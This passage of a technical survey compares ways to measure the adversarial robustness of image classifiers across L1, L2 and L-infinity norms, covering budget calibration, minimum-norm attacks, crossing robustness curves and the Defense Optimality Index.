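According to the first row, L1 is the hardest of the standard budgets to defend against, and matching the L-infinity budget of 8/255 would take an L2 budget of about 1.0 and an L1 budget of about 7, which is smaller than the usual 12. According to the other two rows, L-infinity is the hardest, and a matching L1 budget would have to be larger than 12.

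Targeted attacks are easier to withstand, which should raise all three accuracies in the first row. But the L1 accuracy is almost the same as the ResNet-18's. Kang and colleagues report trouble training against large L1 and L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, so their L1 networks may have been weaker than they could have been. The interpolation is also coarse, because the nearest L1 budgets in their calibration are 6.1 and 24.5.

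The last two rows show that budgets matched on one set of networks can stop matching as networks improve. With the ResNet-18, L1 at 12 is 11.4 points easier to defend against than L-infinity at 8/255. With the much larger WideResNet, which got its L1 robustness from fine-tuning, the difference is 4.6 points.

The L1 specialist of Maini and colleagues would be a more extreme reference, because its accuracy is 7.9% at a budget of 12. Calibrating with it would make 12 look far too large and would give the "max" network's L1 accuracy of 48.6% a competitiveness ratio of 615.

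Kang and colleagues recommend using their ResNet-50 and ResNet-56 accuracies as the reference even when scoring other architectures, so that scores remain comparable. They repeated part of the ImageNet experiment with new random seeds, and separately with 50 attack steps instead of 200, and found only minor changes. These checks do not test whether a better training method would change the accuracies. Dai and colleagues chose ResNet-18 as their reference partly because it trains quickly, and they point out that with a fixed reference, better architectures can get higher ratios. They plan to add stronger attacks as new ones appear, which would change the reference accuracies and require new scores for older networks.

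Keeping the reference fixed stops the budgets from drifting, but they then reflect what was hard to defend against when they were calibrated. Updating the reference keeps the budgets current but makes old and new scores incomparable. Either choice can work if researchers state which reference they used.

Matching budgets by difficulty also doesn't account for which perturbations an attacker can make. Someone who puts a sticker on an object can change a few pixels completely, while someone with access to the image file can change all of them slightly. These attacks may be equally hard to defend against, but a particular system might face only one. Kang and colleagues deliberately allow visible perturbations, because real attackers don't have to stay invisible, and limit their size only where images start to confuse people. On MNIST, an L-infinity budget of 0.3 can already change the digit,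 so L1 and L2 budgets matched to it could do the same.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019, rewritten in 2023), a later version of the calibration paper, drops the division by trained accuracy. It scores ImageNet networks by their average accuracy against eight attacks, none of which is an Lp attack on pixel values. Each attack has a low, a medium and a high strength. The main score uses the medium strength, at which a study with human participants checked that images keep their meaning. The score no longer depends on a reference network, but an attack that defeats every network no longer helps to compare them.

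L2 training still beats L-infinity training under the new score. A ResNet-50 trained on L2 attacks at a budget of 5 averages 13.9%, compared with 10.0% for one trained on L-infinity attacks at 8/255. The two training budgets are fairly close in difficulty, since the 2019 calibration pairs 8/255 with an L2 budget of 4.71, and the networks have similar clean accuracy (56.1% and 54.5%). The L-infinity-trained network does better against L-infinity attacks at 4/255, with 38.9% accuracy compared with 34.1% for the L2-trained one.

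## Comparing defenses over all budgets instead of one

Kang and colleagues needed reference networks to choose their budgets. Within a single norm, researchers can avoid choosing a budget by comparing defenses on their whole robustness curves.

### Minimum-norm attacks

An attack with a fixed budget shows only whether it found a harmful perturbation within that budget. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The size of the perturbation it finds serves as the image's distance to the decision boundary. Robust accuracy at any budget is the share of images whose distance is larger than that budget, so a single run gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. Images that the model already gets wrong have a distance of zero.

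Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, describe an attack of this kind for the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms:

1. Estimate the distance to the boundary as the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient, which is exact for a linear classifier, and use it as the first budget.
2. Take a step along the gradient, then pull the perturbation back into the norm ball and the range of valid pixel values.
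3. If the perturbation fools the model, keep it if it is the smallest so far, and shrink the budget by a small percentage. If it doesn't, enlarge the budget, using a new estimate as in step 1 until the first success and a small percentage after that.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with smaller and smaller adjustments, so that the search settles near the boundary.

Other minimum-norm attacks search differently. Carlini and Wagner's attack weighs the size of the perturbation against the model's confidence and has to tune that balance for each image. FAB, which Croce and Hein used for their L2 curves, moves along the decision boundary toward the original image.

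Fixed-budget attacks can also produce a curve, but they have to run many times. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* did this with a binary search for the smallest successful budget on each image. Either way, the measured curve is an upper bound on the true one, like any robust accuracy measured with an attack.

### Curves that cross

If one network's curve lies above another's everywhere, the choice of budget doesn't affect which is more robust in that norm. But curves often cross. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* measured the robust accuracy of small CIFAR-10 networks at three common L-infinity budgets, and the table gives the results in percent. MMR is the single-norm version of the margin regularizer behind MMR-Universal.

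| L-infinity budget | Adversarial training | Wong and Kolter's certifiable training | MMR with adversarial training | MMR-Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62 | 57 | 58 | 46 |
| 4/255 | 32 | 43 | 37 | 26 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 27 | 16 | 9 |

Adversarial training drops from first place to last as the budget grows. The paper also proves that two classifiers' robustness curves can cross any number of times. For any two disjoint finite sets of budgets, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

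Two trained networks can also rank differently under different norms at budgets researchers normally use together. A network trained with MMR for L2 is more robust than one trained with MMR-Universal at an L-infinity budget of 2/255, but less robust at an L2 budget of 0.1.

The curves can also show signs that a network was tuned to the budget used to test it. For two networks trained with MMR on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the curves change slope at about 0.1, the L-infinity budget they were trained for. Training may have moved the decision boundary just past that distance for many images, which a test at 0.1 alone couldn't reveal.

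### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues applied minimum-norm attacks to 20 CIFAR-10 defenses and 10 ImageNet defenses in L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. They combined several attacks because the best one varies from image to image. They used a greedy procedure to set how many queries (forward or backward passes through the network) each attack received. At each step, the procedure gave more queries to the attack that lowered the combined curves most per added query. They judged attacks by whole curves because an attack can do well at one budget and poorly at others, a reason *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) also gives.

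They built the combinations on 17 of the models and checked them on the other 13. At the standard budgets, the largest combination, with 12,000 queries, was at least as strong as AutoAttack on 29 of the 30 models in L2, 20 in L1 and 13 in L-infinity. AutoAttack's advantage in L-infinity averaged only 0.2 points on the 13 held-out models. But all the attacks use gradients, so a defense that masks gradients, as the threshold filters on MNIST do, could still score too high.

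To compare defenses, Scionis and colleagues construct an imaginary best model, the defense frontier. For each image, it takes the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves:

frontier distance = maximum over all models of (smallest harmful perturbation found for that model)

The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a model is

DOI = area under the model's robustness curve / area under the frontier's curve

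Both areas run from a budget of zero to the point where the frontier's accuracy reaches zero. Suppose there are two models and four images, with these distances:

| Image | Model A | Model B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.85 |

At a budget of 0.5, model A has a robust accuracy of 75% and model B has 50%. At 0.7, A has 0% and B still has 50%, so the curves cross between these budgets. The area under A's curve is 0.2 × 100% + 0.4 × 75% = 0.5, which is also A's average distance. The two are equal for any model, because each image adds to the area in proportion to its distance. The index is therefore 0.5/0.85 = 59% for A and 0.625/0.85 = 74% for B.

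The frontier is a stricter standard than the best model at each budget. The two models fail on different images, so at a budget of 0.5 the frontier's accuracy is 100%, although neither model exceeds 75%.

Changing the pool can change the models' scores but not their order, because within one norm the index always ranks models by average distance. If a third model has a distance of 2.4 on the first image and gets the other three wrong, the frontier's average rises to 1.3. The scores of A and B fall to 38% and 48%, but their average distances don't change, so B stays ahead.

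*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already recommended the mean or median distance as the most useful single number. The mean and median can rank defenses differently. In the example, A has the larger median distance, 0.6 against 0.55.

### How far the ranks move

Scionis and colleagues ranked the defenses by their AutoAttack accuracy at ten budgets to see how much the ranking depends on the budget. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defenses moved at least five places over the range. Under L-infinity on ImageNet, all ten defenses moved at least two places.

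These counts make the changes look somewhat larger than they are. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5, ten of the CIFAR-10 models have accuracies between 64.2% and 71.1%, so a difference of a few points can move a model several places in the ranking. At very small budgets, the ranking approaches the one for clean images, and at very large budgets, a handful of images can determine the ranking.

Comparing the standard ranking with the index gives a better idea of what a single budget misses. In L-infinity on CIFAR-10, the two nearly agree. C6, a network from Gowal and others, rises from third place at 8/255 to first, the fourth and fifth models swap places, and the rest stay in order apart from ties. In L2 the differences are much larger:

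| Model | Training norm | Accuracy at 0.5 | Rank at 0.5 | DOI | Rank by DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | L2 | 77.1 | 1 | 82.0 | 1 |
| C2 | L2 | 73.4 | 2 | 70.4 | 4 |
| C19 | L-infinity | 71.1 | 4 | 59.5 | 8 |
| C4 | L-infinity | 70.9 | 5 | 58.3 | 9 |
| C8 | L1 | 62.2 | 14 | 73.9 | 3 |
| C9 | L-infinity, L2 and L1 | 58.9 | 16 | 60.4 | 7 |

The two networks trained on L1 attacks, C8 and C9, rise the most, probably because L1 training includes some very large L2 perturbations. Maini and colleagues trained C9 with an L1 budget of 12, which allows L2 changes of up to about 3.5.

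### C9 and C19

At an L2 budget of 0.5, C19 is 12.2 points more accurate than C9, yet C9 scores 0.9 points higher on the index. The ranking reverses because the accuracy curves cross at a larger budget, after which C9 is ahead. The choice of attack doesn't explain the reversal, since the 12,000-query combination gives almost the same accuracies at 0.5 as AutoAttack (70.3% for C19 and 58.9% for C9).

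The index counts a point of accuracy equally at every budget, so a 4-point lead over a range of 1.5 exactly offsets a 12-point deficit over a range of 0.5. C9's lead in the index means its average distance is about 1.5% longer than C19's. A difference that small could easily reverse on another 1,000 images, but the gap at 0.5 is far too large to be chance.

C19 is better if L2 perturbations will stay below about 0.5, and C9 is better if they may be much larger. The index gives the two nearly equal scores because it averages over both situations. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limit of area scores and advise practitioners to also consider which part of the curve matters most to them.

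Something similar happens with L-infinity perturbations on ImageNet. At a budget of 4/255, I3 is more accurate than I1 (53.9% versus 45.2%), but I1 overtakes it at larger budgets, and their scores are almost equal at 75.0 and 74.1.

Some pairs of defenses can be ranked without averaging. In L-infinity, C9's curve lies below C6's at every budget, even when C9 faces only the 4,000-query combination and C6 faces the full 12,000. More queries cannot raise C9's curve, so a practitioner could reject C9 after a third of the queries.

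### The conflict between norms without a test budget

The earlier comparisons between norms depended on test budgets such as 8/255 and 12. The index does not use such budgets, but the conflict between L-infinity and L1 remains. The table gives the scores of five CIFAR-10 models, with their ranks among the 20 models in brackets.

| Model | Training norm | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
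| C6 | L-infinity | 87.7 (1) | 54.2 (16) | 25.5 (14) |
| C8 | L1 | 43.3 (16) | 73.9 (3) | 81.9 (1) |
| C9 | L-infinity, L2 and L1 | 45.6 (15) | 60.4 (7) | 60.0 (3) |
| C10 | L-infinity | 70.7 (9) | 56.4 (13) | 24.2 (16) |
| C11 | L2 | 54.5 (12) | 82.0 (1) | 64.1 (2) |

The best L-infinity model scores 25.5 in L1, and the best L1 model scores 43.3 in L-infinity. Networks trained on L-infinity attacks take the first eleven places in L-infinity, while networks trained on L1 or L2 attacks take the first six in L1.

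Dividing one model's score by another's in the same norm cancels the frontier and leaves the ratio of their average distances. On average, C8 withstands L1 perturbations 3.2 times as large as C6 does, while C6 withstands L-infinity perturbations twice as large as C8. These ratios don't depend on a test budget or on the other models in the pool.

These average distances depend on how each network was trained, including its training budget. C10 and C11 are a fairer pair, because both are ResNet-18s from the same researchers, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli. The L2-trained C11's average distance is 23% shorter than the L-infinity-trained C10's in L-infinity, but 45% longer in L2 and 2.6 times as long in L1. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that L2 training transfers better to other attacks.

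On ImageNet, the same models do well in every norm. I4, from Singh and colleagues, scores 79.5 in L-infinity, 86.3 in L2 and 81.6 in L1. However, all ten ImageNet models were trained on L-infinity attacks, so the L1 frontier includes no model trained on L1 attacks. I4's L1 score shows that it is more robust in L1 than most other L-infinity-trained networks, but we can't infer from it that I4 would compare well with an L1-trained network.

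### How much weight large budgets get

Averaging over all budgets replaces the choice of one budget with a fixed weighting that gives a lot of weight to large distances. Raising one image's distance from 1 to 2 increases the index as much as raising ten images' distances from 0 to 0.1 each.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, studied the same problem for certificates. The average certified radius is also a mean distance, and they showed that it is extremely sensitive to improvements on easy images. They reached the best average on CIFAR-10 partly by discarding hard images from training. They also proved that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. The DOI has a similar weakness in principle. A classifier that always predicts "cat" is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10 images under any perturbation, so if it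 were in the pool, the frontier would never reach zero.

Large budgets may also allow perturbations that change an image's correct label. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* measured the distances between images of different classes in all three norms, whereas Yang and colleagues measured them only in L-infinity. Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the smallest distances are 0.27 in L-infinity, 3.61 in L2 and 130.8 in L1. Half of each is about four to five times the standard budget, so curves that stop there would still cover a wide range of budgets. On MNIST, half the smallest distance is 1.5 in L2 and 9.6 in L1, below the usual budgets of 2 and 10, so no classifier can be fully robust around every image at those budgets.

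The upper end of the budget range was defined differently in earlier area scores. *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) measures the area between a model's accuracy curve and the accuracy of random guessing. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses the area under the curve up to a maximum budget, which the researcher must choose.

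McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, object that a model is useless long before its accuracy falls to the level of guessing. They count the area only up to the budget where accuracy drops below a chosen threshold. In the example with four images, a threshold of 60% gives model A an area of 0.5 and model B an area of 0.225, because B drops below 60% at a budget of 0.3. With a threshold of 25%, which they suggest as a default for ten classes, B has the larger area, 0.625.

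The accuracy threshold also affects how real networks rank. McCoppin and colleagues compared an undefended CIFAR-10 network with three trained on L2 attacks. The undefended network ranked first at thresholds above about 95%, and the one trained at a budget of 0.25 ranked first between 85% and 95%. At lower thresholds, networks trained at larger budgets did best. A threshold may be easier to justify than a budget because it can be based on the consequences of errors in a particular application, but changing it can still reverse a ranking.

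### No exchange rate between norms

The index scores each model separately in each norm, with no rule for weighing a gain in L1 robustness against a loss in L-infinity. Averaging the scores would supply a weighting, but it would depend on the pool of models that sets the frontier. Over L-infinity, L2 and L1, C11 averages 66.9 and C8 averages 66.4. If the L1 frontier were 10% lower, every L1 score would rise by a ninth, and C8 would lead with 69.4 against 69.2. The pool can therefore change how models rank on the average, though not how they rank within a single norm. Scionis and colleagues publish a fixed pool so that new defenses are measured against the same frontier. This keeps scores comparable, but the weighting implied by averaging them is still arbitrary.

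Union accuracy has the same problem. One could scale all three budgets together, from zero up to several times 8/255, 0.5 and 12, and plot the share of images classified correctly under every attack, but the shape of the curve would still depend on the ratio between the three budgets.

### What researchers and leaderboards report

In 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advised researchers to plot accuracy against the budget until accuracy reaches 0%. The plot also helps check the attack, because an attack that still fails on some images with an unlimited budget has been applied incorrectly. The same year, Göpfert and colleagues proposed replacing accuracy at a single budget with robustness curves.

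Few papers followed this advice at first. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at only one budget, and five used a few. The other five covered budgets extensively, but three of them were about randomized smoothing, which produces a radius for each image anyway. Only Maini and colleagues had a full experimental analysis that didn't rely on randomization.

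Leaderboards still use single budgets. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models by their AutoAttack accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The benchmark covers more than 120 models across L-infinity, L2 and common image corruptions, according to its paper, *RobustBench*.

The computation needed to test at many budgets used to be a good reason to test at only one, but it is a weaker reason now. AutoAttack needed up to 7,566 queries to test one of the CIFAR-10 models at a single L2 budget, while the smallest combination by Scionis and colleagues produces a whole curve with 4,000. AutoAttack needs fewer queries for weak models because it stops working on an image once an attack succeeds.
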